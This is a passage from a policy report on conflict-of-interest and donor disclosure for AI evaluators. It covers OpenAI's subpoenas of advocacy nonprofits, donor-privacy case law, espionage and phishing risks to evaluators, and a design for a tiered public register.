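OpenAI's chief strategy officer said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case. Encode had filed a brief in the case, and the court accepted it. He said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence and uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that having a sheriff's office deliver them was standard procedure. An OpenAI lawyer also said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

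Encode's general counsel replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to him. The Midas Project's founder said his group had also attacked Musk's AI company, in terms that made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

#### What the recipients said it cost them

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, describes how The Midas Project's founder learned of his subpoena one evening in August, when his roommate texted that a man was at their door with legal documents. The founder later said that insurers had refused to cover the organisation because of news about the subpoena. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he suggested that intimidation was one way to restrict what a group says and that "making them uninsurable" was another. This is his account of the insurers' reasons, but a nonprofit with one employee would find it hard to operate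 without insurance.

The San Francisco Foundation received its subpoena after it led a petition to California's attorney general. The subpoenas also affected organisations that OpenAI had not contacted. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists them among the things that have unsettled nonprofit and foundation leaders.

#### What the courts decided

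On 29 August 2025 a magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking more information about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy it and any role Meta had played in the offer (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). In January 2026 another judge sent Musk's claims to a jury trial (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). Neither decision settled whether OpenAI was entitled to the nonprofits' records. The lost insurance and the worry came from receiving the subpoenas, so a later ruling for the nonprofits could not have undone either.

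A public list of major funders might have spared Encode part of OpenAI's subpoena. If the list had shown that Musk gave Encode nothing, OpenAI would have had a weaker excuse for asking about its funders. Encode's general counsel conceded that a request limited to Musk and Encode's funders might have seemed to be in good faith. But OpenAI could also have used a list of every donor to decide whom to subpoena next.

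Evaluators have more to lose than campaigners because a developer can also end their access to its models. Their donors may also be vulnerable. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic supplied 38 per cent of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and OpenAI has since dismissed staff in a dispute over contacts with outside evaluators.

### The case for naming donors with shares

OpenAI asked a fair question, though it may have been wrong about Encode. Readers would want to know if Musk had paid for a harsh report on OpenAI, or if a large Anthropic shareholder had paid for a gentle one on Anthropic. Such a donor can gain or lose money because of what the evaluator publishes, and can stop giving if he dislikes it. A nonprofit evaluator's tie to such a donor is arguably the one the public most needs to see. It is also hard to discover, as the dispute over Dustin Moskovitz's foundation and METR showed.

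A billionaire investor is also much less vulnerable to reprisals than the NAACP's members in Alabama were. He has lawyers and probably bodyguards, and nobody can fire him. If the names of donors like him stay secret, a rule written to protect dissidents hides the people with the most influence over the field.

Public lists can help people who want to frighten donors. Smith's essay *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, named after the case, describes a group that used campaign finance records in 2008 to write to nearly 10,000 conservative donors. The group threatened to publicise their names if they kept giving, and hoped that contributions would "dry up". The episode shows that some people will try to intimidate donors this way, but not how many donors stopped giving.

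Many donors with a stake in a developer are far from billionaires. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic owns $2 million of its shares and gives $20,000 to an evaluator. Her employer could fire her over the gift, and loss of employment was one of the reprisals in the Alabama case. Readers would learn almost as much from a line such as "12 per cent of revenue from Anthropic employees" as from her name. They would learn much more from the name of an outside investor who supplies a third of the budget, because they could look up his board seats and other investments. A register could therefore name large donors with a stake in a developer but group current employees by employer, unless losing one employee's gifts would threaten the evaluator's budget.

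### Whether a law limited to those donors would survive

Suppose a state required evaluators to name any donor who supplied at least 10 per cent of their revenue and owned at least $1 million of shares in an AI developer. No Supreme Court ruling covers a rule quite like this, but several cases are relevant.

| Case | Information demanded | Who would see it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) | A group's ordinary members | State officials | Group could refuse |
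| *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960) | Every organisation a teacher joined or regularly supported | School authorities, who could pass it on | Struck down |
| *Doe v. Reed* (2010) | Signers of referendum petitions | The public | Generally upheld |
| *Bonta* (2021) | Charities' major donors | State officials | Struck down |
| *First Choice* (2026) | Most of one charity's donors | State officials | Charity may sue |

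The rule fits its purpose much better than California's did. It would cover a few dozen organisations instead of 60,000, and readers would use the information whenever they judged a report, while California needed its lists only in the few cases that led to an investigation. The Arkansas law in *Shelton* failed because many of the memberships it asked about had nothing to do with a teacher's fitness to teach. A donor's shares in the company under evaluation are plainly relevant. (The same case is a reason not to ask individual evaluators for all their affiliations.)

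The rule's main weakness is that it makes donors' names public, whereas California at least tried to keep its lists private. A court would ask whether a milder requirement would work, such as an entry saying that "an investor in Anthropic" gave 30 per cent of an evaluator's revenue. The state would need to explain why not, and might argue that readers cannot check a description without a name. It should also record why it rejected the alternatives, because California's failure to consider any counted against it.

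The justices also disagree about how strict the test should be. In *Bonta*, Clarence Thomas wanted strict scrutiny, which allows only the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. Samuel Alito and Gorsuch left the choice open. Under strict scrutiny, a law that required names might well fail, because the government would struggle to show that the unnamed entry, a less restrictive option, was inadequate.

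An exemption for donors in danger would help. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has suggested that groups could be exempt from an otherwise valid disclosure rule if they showed burdens like the NAACP's. A state could write such an exemption into law by letting a donor ask the registrar to withhold her name, as an evaluator might.

Asking donors about their shares might put some of them off, but with a 10 per cent threshold an evaluator would never have to ask more than ten of them.

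### Commands, conditions and contracts

The First Amendment restricts governments, so a private body has more freedom to require disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum could refuse membership to any evaluator that won't name its large donors with a stake in a developer. An evaluator could also write the condition into its gift agreements, so that anyone who gives above a certain amount agrees to disclose relevant shareholdings and be named. Donors who object could give elsewhere, and the evaluator would lose some gifts, but it wouldn't betray anyone's trust if the condition applied only to new donations. If it had already promised a donor anonymity, it could report the kind of tie and state that it was withholding the name.

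Conditions set by a government are harder to classify. California's demand worked as a command, because a charity that refused could not raise money in the state. Charities also send Schedule B to the federal tax authority. Since 2020 this requirement has mainly applied to those organised under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, according to the Institute for Free Speech (2021), which campaigns for donor privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested in *Bonta* that the federal requirement might raise different issues, because the government was granting a tax exemption in return.

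California's two AI laws fall on different sides of that line. AB 1405 requires anyone who conducts a covered audit to register, so a donor field in that register would look like the command that failed in *Bonta*. Designation as an independent verification organisation under SB 813 is optional and looks more like the tax exemption, so the state could more easily defend asking about donors there. It could not rely entirely on designation being optional, because teachers in Arkansas were also free to find other work, and the Court still struck down the condition on their jobs. If a later law required developers to hire only designated organisations, an evaluator that kept its donors private would lose that business, and the condition would be much closer to a command.

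## Security risks to developers from a public list of evaluators

Naming evaluators could also put the developers they examine at risk. An evaluator may have used an unreleased model, read internal documents or learned about a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Someone who wants this information could deceive, bribe or threaten the evaluator instead of breaking into the company. A public register would help that person choose whom to approach, and if it listed evaluators' debts and relatives, it might also suggest ways to manipulate or pressure them.

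The secrets evaluators hold can be valuable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, says outside assessors may receive a version of a model with fewer safeguards than the public version will have, as well as documents about its known vulnerabilities, so that they don't waste time finding them again. The Forum expects assessors to show that they can protect such material before receiving it, and advises developers to share no more than the work requires. Sharing less also limits what a spy could gain by recruiting an evaluator. For example, the six METR staff at Anthropic cannot see its model architecture.

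### What each kind of entry could give away

An evaluator's name reveals little by itself. A spy would find it more useful if the register also showed, for instance, that the evaluator had employee-level access to a developer's systems, had started work there last week and owed a lot of money.

| Entry | What it could give away | How much is usually public already |
|---|---|---|
| Name and employer | Who may know a developer's secrets | Most of it, on team pages and in papers |
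| Past jobs | Whom she knows, and what she would find believable | Most of it, on networking sites |
| Level of access | Whether she is worth the effort | Often the organisation's access, seldom the individual's |
| Dates of a current evaluation | That an unreleased model is ready for testing | Little before the release |
| Shares | Her wealth, and which company's success matters to her | Very little |
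| Debts | Whether she may need money | Very little |
| Relatives | Who else a spy could approach or threaten | Some, on social media |

Even if nobody approaches the evaluator, a rival who sees a new entry in the register could make a good guess at the developer's launch date, because outside tests often start shortly before a release. Publishing the entry after the launch would mostly remove this risk.

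### How spies and hackers approach researchers

In January 2021 Google reported that hackers backed by the North Korean government had spent months posing as security researchers. They ran a research blog and several social media accounts, contacted real researchers and proposed working together. They sent those who agreed files containing hidden malware. The targets studied software flaws, including unfixed ones, and AI evaluators often have similar knowledge. In 2023 Google reported that the hackers had tried again, in one case talking with a target for months.

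*Security Brief*, from the cybersecurity company Proofpoint, describes a May 2024 email attack on fewer than ten AI specialists, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The sender pretended to be a user with a problem and asked them to open an attachment, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. The hackers' software contained signs that they spoke Chinese, but Proofpoint could not confidently link the emails to the aims of any particular state.

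In 2026 hackers impersonated a former senior official in the White House science office and emailed AI policy specialists, inviting them to join an advisory committee that did not exist. Anyone who replied got a link to a page designed to steal passwords. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that the same group had earlier impersonated a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on military uses of Claude.

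This campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. One of them, another former White House official, thought his invitation was "slightly, nebulously off" and discovered the fraud by asking others in the field. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the emails to a group aligned with China. The group has targeted think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least April 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

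Hackers could impersonate evaluators as well as target them. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team, so they have little reason to be suspicious of a question from someone at METR. A register would give hackers names to use, though METR's website already provides names. The register could also make impersonation harder by providing a verified way to contact each evaluator's organisation.

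#### Job offers and personal approaches

Some spies offer money to get information. International Business Times UK's *FBI Reveals China's Exploitation of Trump's Federal Layoffs* reports that the FBI seized 13 fake consulting websites in June 2026. Chinese intelligence operatives allegedly used the sites to advertise jobs to current and former officials with security clearances, then pressed applicants for inside information. The scheme reportedly reached more people after mass layoffs left many of those officials looking for work. The FBI's warning that month also listed academics among the targets, according to Hasasu (2026), in *FBI, devlet görevlilerinden Çin istihbaratına karşı dikkatli olmalarını istedi*.

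444's *Egy titokzatos kínai hálózat ajánl munkát a kirúgott amerikai szövetségi dolgozóknak* (2025), a Hungarian summary of a Reuters investigation, describes a similar network of fake consultancies and recruiters that sought out former officials and AI researchers. Reuters could not establish that the Chinese government was behind the network or that it had recruited anyone, and the Chinese embassy denied involvement. Evaluators who do short consulting jobs might not find such an offer strange. It would be most tempting to someone short of money, so debts are probably the most dangerous thing a register could publish.

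Other approaches happen in person. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, summarising a New York Times investigation, describes how a woman approached a Google AI engineer at a gym in New York. She claimed to come from a town near his own and to share his love of climbing. Google's security team later told him that she was very probably a spy. A team member said suspected cases of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. No sensible register of interests would include the details her story relied on, a home town and a hobby.

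Spies can also use threats. In October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of following and intimidating a Palantir employee on Russia's instructions because of the company's support for Ukraine.

Nobody knows how common such approaches are. Key4biz cites an American defence agency's count of about 2,900 attempts by foreigners in fiscal 2025 to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances, about 7 per cent more than the year before. That count covers every kind of technology. The real number may be higher, because companies and the government sometimes played down suspected spying to protect business, according to former FBI officials cited in *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers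 are worried enough to recruit from American intelligence agencies.

None of these cases involved an embedded evaluator. That is only mildly reassuring, because the programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are new and the people in them may be more attractive targets than earlier evaluators were.

### Whether AI makes a list easier to exploit

The head of the FBI's counterintelligence division thinks AI has helped foreign agents recruit people. In a video described in Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage*, he explains that these agents use AI-generated personas and online consultancies. They may first ask for something harmless, such as a research paper, and later for company secrets. Fluent writing makes the approach harder to recognise as foreign or false.

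In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 participants and counted how many clicked on the link. Emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself got clicks from 54 per cent of recipients, the same as emails by human experts, while ordinary emails not tailored to the recipient got 12 per cent. The AI system looked up the participants in public sources, and what it found was accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. The groups were small and the experiment measured clicks rather than stolen secrets, but the difference between tailored and ordinary emails was large.

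This result suggests that a public register could expose evaluators to more attackers, because AI makes convincing messages cheaper to produce and a small criminal group might now attempt what once took a skilled team. AI makes less difference to a spy agency, which could already write to a few dozen evaluators by hand. The AI system also built its profiles without any register, and as such systems improve, a ready-made list saves an attacker less work.

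Real campaigns haven't always used AI carefully. The 13 websites that the FBI seized had AI-generated photographs, but one also had testimonials from characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reports a growing number of campaigns that imitate ChatGPT, Claude and other products. This growth shows that AI is popular bait, but it doesn't show that AI wrote the messages or that they worked.

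### Secrets that reach rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI also fear that embedded evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. Employees who change jobs have already caused such disputes. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, Apple and OpenAI have been litigating claims that poached employees took confidential files, and Musk's xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI. In January 2026, a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI and giving them to China.

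In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in a conference room. Investigators reportedly found recordings of dozens of meetings on his computer. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors said they had no evidence that he was working for a foreign government.

All of these people were employees. Developers have thousands of employees and only a few embedded evaluators, so evaluators are probably a small part of the problem. But an evaluator may visit several developers in a year, which few employees do, and her job is to look for the kind of information that a company guards most closely.

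Each of the measures under discussion would have a drawback. Company employees who watched the evaluators might stop someone from copying files, but they could not stop her from remembering what she read. Other staff would also be less likely to speak frankly with a colleague listening. A ban on working at two developers at once would be easier to enforce. It would have to apply to individuals rather than organizations, because METR already has projects at both Anthropic and OpenAI and would otherwise have to give one up. Even then, the ban would prevent the same person from comparing two developers' safeguards while both were still in use.

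Developers usually protect themselves with confidentiality agreements. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause can also cover disclosure to a rival, and it remains relevant after the evaluator leaves. However, a developer may struggle to prove that a rival's sudden improvement came from what a particular person remembered.

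A public record of placements would show a developer's rivals whom to hire. A rival could benefit without doing anything illegal. An evaluator who has spent four months at OpenAI is a good candidate for many jobs at Anthropic, and some of what she knows would inevitably influence her work there. The record would also help OpenAI notice that she had moved, but OpenAI could require her by contract to report the move. The fear of leaks to rivals is therefore a reason for evaluators to tell the host developer about their other work, but not much of a reason to tell the public. The public needs the information to judge whether the prospect of a job affected an evaluator's report.

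### What a register would add to public information

Hackers can already find many evaluators. Nonprofits list their staff, researchers sign their papers, and developers credit outside testers in system cards. Proofpoint said that almost all the email addresses targeted in campaigns by the group behind the May 2024 emails appeared to be public. Its analysts also used open sources to connect the recipients to the AI organisation, so a hostile intelligence service could presumably have done the same.

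A public list of AI evaluators' names would save some effort but reveal nothing new, because the field is small enough that a competent spy could compile the same list by hand in days. By contrast, critics of the STOCK Act feared that someone would combine thousands of officials' financial reports, which would take software.

A register would add more risk if it linked names to access. News reports do not name the six METR staff at Anthropic, so a spy would have to work out who they are, perhaps by watching who comes and goes. A register that listed their names and start dates would give the spy that information. It would also let readers check whether any of the six used to work for Anthropic, but most of that benefit would remain if the names were withheld until the evaluators' report came out. By then the evaluators may no longer have access, and some of what they know will be out of date.

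A register would also be most useful to people with few resources. A large intelligence service does not need one, but a lone harasser, a small-time fraudster or an employee of a rival might never have bothered to look for evaluators, and a searchable list would make them much easier to find.

A developer that preferred not to reveal its choice of evaluator could exaggerate the risk of spies using the list. It should have to explain what an entry would add to information that is already public, such as on the evaluator's website or in a press release announcing the partnership.

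### Full declaration without publication

Leaving a tie undeclared can be riskier than publishing it, because anyone who discovers it can use it as leverage. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive apologised for an extramarital affair with a woman whom American officials believed to be a Chinese spy. *China is outshining the US at the spy game* (Feng, 2026) reports that she had been an executive at a company that became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia. The affair was therefore a possible conflict of interest even if she was not a spy. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that secrets had leaked, and China's foreign ministry called the allegation a smear.

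Governments deal with this problem through security vetting. Applicants for a US security clearance must tell investigators about their relatives, foreign contacts and money problems, among other things. Investigators check the answers and officials decide whether to grant the clearance, but the government does not publish the form. A debt does not necessarily disqualify an applicant, particularly if she has reported it and is paying it off. Once officials know about it, a blackmailer can no longer threaten to tell them. Publishing the debt would do less to protect her, because anyone seeking to recruit an insider would learn that she might need money.

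AI evaluators could give their fullest declarations to the fewest people. ISED Canada similarly suggests sharing test results at different levels of detail with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. Apollo Research tries to keep sensitive information "to as few people as is practical". Developers should probably not see everything in a declaration, though, because a company that knew about an evaluator's debts or her brother's legal troubles could use that knowledge to pressure her. An independent body could vet her and tell the developer only whether she had passed.

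Vetting could also be unfair to evaluators with foreign ties. Developers employ many people from abroad, and Mint reports that much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. Some Trump administration officials regard employing Chinese nationals as a security weakness. If a register published foreign family ties, readers might suspect an evaluator because their parents live in Shanghai, and a foreign government could learn whose parents to threaten. Such ties matter for security but seldom for judging whether a report is biased towards a developer, so they belong in the confidential declaration.

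#### The theft of personnel records

Confidential declarations are safe only if the authority can protect them. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept the government's vetting records, disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for a background check, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints and, in a related theft, the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. American officials blamed China, which denied that its government was responsible.

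The theft shows that personal information can be exposed even if it is never published. The stolen records included information about spouses who had never applied for a clearance, because applicants had to declare it. A registrar for AI evaluators would be a much smaller target, but it would have far less money for security than the American government. It could reduce the harm from a theft by collecting only the information it needs and deleting it when the look-back period ends. For debts, an official might look at the details, record that they are not a concern and return the documents.

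The stolen files could also expose people who weren't in them. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew some officers from the American embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The files included State Department employees but not CIA officers, so someone could compare them with the embassy's staff and see who was missing. An AI register could create the same problem if it left out only the evaluators with the deepest access. It would be safer to delay publishing the names of everyone on embedded projects, including those whose work isn't especially sensitive.

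An authority that keeps declarations secret also has to act on them. According to New York Times reporting that Dorfman and Cadell cite, President Trump held back information about the Nvidia chief executive's relationship for a year because he feared harming the company. An AI registrar could be similarly reluctant to exclude a well-known evaluator from a project that both a developer and the government want. Someone outside the registrar's office who can read the full files would need to check a sample of its decisions.

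## What each field of a register should show

An evaluator's debts usually belong in a confidential declaration, while her past job at a developer can be made public. Most other ties are harder to classify. Sectors with long-standing disclosure rules have about half a dozen ways to publish part of a declaration and keep the rest confidential.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Publicly named | Published | Withheld or delayed | Who sees the full declaration | Who grants exemptions |
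|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators under AEF-1 | The organisation | Ties it considers relevant to a report | Ties it considers irrelevant | The evaluator itself | The evaluator itself |
| California's AI auditors | The auditor's business | Services and methods | All ties | Nobody collects one | Auditors redact their own trade secrets |
| EU's AI Act experts | Each expert | Declaration of interests | Probably relatives' names | AI Office | Unclear |
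| UN's AI experts | Each expert | Short biography | Declarations | The UN | Unclear |
| American doctors | Doctor and company | Payments, with amounts | Relatives' names; some research payments, for up to four years | Federal health agency | Companies can delay some research payments |
| British doctors | Those who don't refuse | Payments from each company | Names of those who refuse; individual research payments | The paying company | The paying company |
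| FDA advisers | Each adviser | Interests that needed a waiver | Other finances | FDA | FDA |
| American audit partners | The lead partner | Audits she led | Shares and family | The accounting firm | Nobody |
| British auditors | The person who signs | Audits she signed | Her name, if there is serious danger | The accounting firm | The audited company |
| Senior American officials | The official | Assets, in value bands | Exact values; homes | Ethics officials | Office of Government Ethics, for some temporary experts |
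| Less senior American officials | Nobody | Nothing | Everything | Ethics officials | Not needed |
| American judges | The judge | Shares and trades | Details that could endanger someone | A committee of judges | The same committee |
| American charities | Officers | Annual accounts | Most donors' names | Federal tax authority | Not needed |

Few of these systems need to publish a relative's name, and when Lithuania tried to, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it. Most also give someone a fuller account than they give the public. California is an exception because the state will not collect a list of auditors' ties at all.

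Many of the differences depend on whether anyone can take a conflicted person off the work. An ethics official who reads a confidential form can keep the filer away from a contract, so the public has less need to know what the filer owns. A doctor can keep treating patients after a drug company buys him dinner, so his patients have to judge the tie for themselves. AI evaluators are in a similar position to the doctor, because no outside authority can take them off a project.

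British companies can grant themselves exemptions, and so can evaluators that follow AEF-1, but American judges have to convince a committee. An AI register should follow the American courts and require a committee to approve each exemption.

### Ways to publish part of a declaration

| Method | What it protects | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Value bands | Someone's exact wealth | Large differences within a band |
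| Categories in place of names | Relatives, friends and small donors | How senior or how close the person is |
| Delayed publication | Unreleased models and people with current access | The tie, at a time when readers may need it |
| Disclosure only when someone waives a conflict | People who have stood aside or sold their shares | Conflicts that the authority wrongly considered harmless |
| Sealed declaration to an authority | Almost everything | Almost everything, including whether the authority acted |
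| Totals for a whole organisation | Individual staff and donors | Who had a tie to which evaluation |

Value bands usually come with a threshold below which nobody has to report. Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more, which is a low threshold for an organisation that received a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. At a nonprofit with a budget of $200,000, the same threshold could hide a donor who supplied a third of the money. A threshold for donations should therefore be a share of revenue, perhaps combined with a fixed sum.

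An entry that gives a category instead of a name can hide more than the person's identity. "Partner employed by OpenAI" could describe a receptionist or the head of research, so the entry should also state whether the partner works on the model under evaluation. For evaluators' own backgrounds, Staufer and colleagues suggest anonymising and combining the details, which works well in a large organisation but gives little protection in a team of three.

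METR uses a private version of disclosure by waiver. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. This keeps resolved conflicts out of the reports, but METR itself decides which conflicts are resolved. If it moved someone with a conflict from writing the conclusions to checking the figures, it might decide that there was nothing left to disclose. An annual count of the conflicts it considers resolved would at least show how often it makes that decision.

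Totals are useful only if readers know what they include. Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* puts earned revenue at about 20 per cent of the organisation's funding. Transluce had not done a paid evaluation by November 2026, so this revenue presumably came from other work, and the percentage does not show who paid for that work.

A register can combine these methods. For example, the registrar could keep the exact value of a shareholding under seal and publish a value band when the evaluation comes out.

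### One invented evaluator under four systems

Suppose Ana works for a nonprofit and spends six weeks reviewing the safety of a new model from Alder, a publicly traded developer. She used to work for Alder and still owns $40,000 of its shares. Her husband is an engineer at Birch, a rival developer. In the third week, Alder offers her a job. Personal donations from Alder's staff make up 30 per cent of the nonprofit's revenue, a slightly smaller share than Transluce received from Anthropic's employees in 2025.

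The table shows what the public would learn.

| Tie | AEF-1 | A system like Open Payments | Confidential form | Tiered register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder shares | The holding, perhaps without its value | Nothing | Nothing | The holding, in a value band |
| Husband's job | Only if the nonprofit considers it relevant | Nothing | Nothing | That her partner works for Birch |
| Job offer | Only if the nonprofit considers it relevant | Perhaps an interview trip, the following year | Nothing | The offer and how she responded |
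| Donations from Alder's staff | Only if the nonprofit considers them relevant | Nothing | Nothing | Share of revenue and number of donors |

AEF-1 covers any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, so a conscientious nonprofit would disclose all four ties. A less conscientious one could rely on the checklist and truthfully answer that nobody on the evaluation works for Alder or a competitor, since Ana's husband isn't on the team and she has only received an offer.

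A system like Open Payments would tell the public little about Ana's ties, because companies report what they give to people and none of her ties is a payment from Alder. The shares would be exempt because they are publicly traded. The donations come from Alder's employees, so the company would have nothing to report. The system would be much better at revealing fees or free computing credits.

With a confidential form, an ethics official would learn about Ana's shares and her husband's employer, and could take her off the project before it began. If she was still on it in the third week, the American rule on job negotiations would require her to step aside. The public would learn nothing but might still get a less biased report. That would depend on the official doing the job properly, and a form about Ana's own finances would not cover the nonprofit's donations.

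*A tiered register.* Suppose the registrar let Ana run tests but not write conclusions, and she left the project when the offer arrived. The public entry might read:

- Role: ran tests for three weeks; did not write the conclusions
- Past job: research engineer at Alder until 2025
- Shares: Alder, $15,001 to $50,000
- Family: partner employed by Birch, not on a competing safety evaluation
- Job offer: received from Alder in week three; left the project the next day
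- Employer: 30 per cent of revenue from 40 Alder employees, none of whom gave more than 3 per cent

The registrar would also have the exact number of shares, Ana's husband's name and the date of the offer. If Ana had stayed on the project, the entry would also need to give the registrar's reason for allowing it.

Ana's shares, the job offer and the donations are reasons for her to go easy on Alder, while her husband's job is a reason to be hard on it. Readers can't assume that these influences cancel out, and the registrar should not turn them into a single score. The job offer may matter most, because a year's pay at a developer could be several times the value of her shares. A register that covered only shareholdings would draw attention to one of her smaller ties.

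### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, offers a fairly detailed set of independence rules for AI auditors:

- Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and disclose indirect conflicts.
- Everyone else on the audit discloses any shares they hold in the company.
- Audit firms do not depend on any one client for a material share of their revenue, and keep audits separate from consulting.
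- People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period.
- Public registers show auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

Ana could therefore work on the evaluation but not lead it. Apollo Research's *Our norms* is stricter and would exclude her from this evaluation altogether. *Frontier AI Auditing* defends the looser rule because many experts own shares in developers, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. It would also let people who have recently left a developer do narrow technical work as subcontractors if a long cooling-off period proved too restrictive. Auditors who depart from the usual safeguards should justify this and disclose it prominently.

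The obvious way around such a rule is to appoint a lead auditor who owns no shares and signs whatever a conflicted subcontractor writes. The paper acknowledges this but argues that people could use a front under any conflict rules. It suggests that lead auditors might sign their findings. Research on company auditors gives mixed support for signatures, and a register describing what each person did would probably help more.

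The paper is less definite about revenue. Other professions often treat a client as material once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors might need a higher limit because there are so few advanced developers. An auditor that divided its work equally among five developers would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. A limit on fees would also not cover Ana's employer, whose 30 per cent comes from donations.

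The paper leaves open how to treat index funds and private shares that former employees cannot quickly sell.

The paper also discusses ways to stop developers from paying their own auditors. The money could come from insurers, a regulator's fund, an industry levy or businesses that use AI in high-risk work. The paper doesn't choose between these options, but it recommends particular attention to payment by insurers or regulators. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits.

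Two of the paper's authors worked for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the company also helped fund AVERI, the institute run by the paper's lead author. These ties are public and don't make the argument about insurers wrong, but a reader has to combine the paper's author list with a news report to notice them. A register could show them together.

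### Who would check a declaration

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors. The government would approve its standards. The nonprofit could inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. It could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Several governments might appoint its board, which would include many people from outside both AI and auditing. The nonprofit would be well suited to keep the register, but creating it would probably take years. The paper suggests that, in the meantime, independent watchdogs publish reports on auditors at least quarterly. Watchdogs could count the blank fields in a register but could not find out the missing information.

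A registrar could begin with a signed statement. USAID's *Sample conflict of interest disclosure form* (2024) had outside evaluators of American aid projects either attest that they had no conflict of interest or describe any they had. A signature makes it harder to claim later that an omission was an oversight, but it does not help anyone discover the omission.

The registrar would catch more if developers separately reported their payments, computing credits and job offers to evaluators, and it investigated any differences from the evaluators' own entries. OpenAI could hardly object in principle, since it has said that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts, according to Reuters. Comparing the reports would not reveal a tie that both sides wanted to hide, so the registrar would also need to inspect documents and hear from whistleblowers.

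*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating advanced AI. The registrar could therefore check a random tenth of them each year by reviewing a few dozen people, and everyone would know that they might be next. The registrar could also attest that each published entry fairly summarizes the full declaration. The paper proposes a similar arrangement for audits, in which the company publishes a summary and the auditor confirms that it is fair.

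Some ties would escape any reasonable check. No document will show that a manager hinted at a job over lunch, or that an evaluator has become friends with the people she is assessing.

### A possible register, field by field

#### Name and role

The register should show each evaluator's name and role when the evaluation comes out. Readers need both to follow someone's work and judge whether a tie matters. Because naming people can expose them to spies or harassment, the register should omit the name, but not the role, of anyone with a safety exemption. The evaluator's employer can confirm who did what, and the lead author can sign the list.

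#### Past jobs

Past jobs are often public already, so publishing them takes away little privacy. The best objection is that readers may take a job as evidence of loyalty to the company, even when the evaluator left because she disagreed with it. She should therefore be free to add a short comment. The registrar can check the dates with the former employer. Entries could expire after three years, except for people who still hold shares in the company.

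#### Shares and other investments

Readers need to know about shares that could affect an evaluator's judgement, but publishing them reveals something about her wealth. The register should therefore publish the company's name and the range of her holding's value only if she stays on the evaluation. These entries should include stock options and shares in competitors of the developer being evaluated.

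A brokerage statement is enough to verify most holdings. The registrar could ask the developer to confirm unsold employee shares and options, and should ask about everyone on the team so that the developer can't tell who declared what.

#### Family and close relationships

If an evaluator's husband works for a developer called Birch, his salary can matter more to her than a few thousand dollars of her own shares. But he never agreed to appear in a register and could suffer because of her findings. The best compromise is usually to list a category such as "partner employed by Birch" without naming him, or a vaguer category if he is in danger.

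The rules must also define whose interests count. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* covers a spouse or domestic partner, dependent children and anyone else in the household. That definition would include an adult sister who shares the evaluator's house but not one who lives next door. A household is easier to define than a close friendship, so the register could publish household ties by category. Other relationships could stay in the sealed declaration unless they involve someone who works on the model. The registrar could verify little of this without intruding on people's lives, so would have to rely mostly on signed statements.

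#### Job talks and offers

A job offer can be worth more than any other tie, and it may arrive halfway through an evaluation. But if the register published every conversation about a job, an evaluator's current employer would learn that she was thinking of leaving, and a developer could damage a critic's reputation by offering her a job she didn't want.

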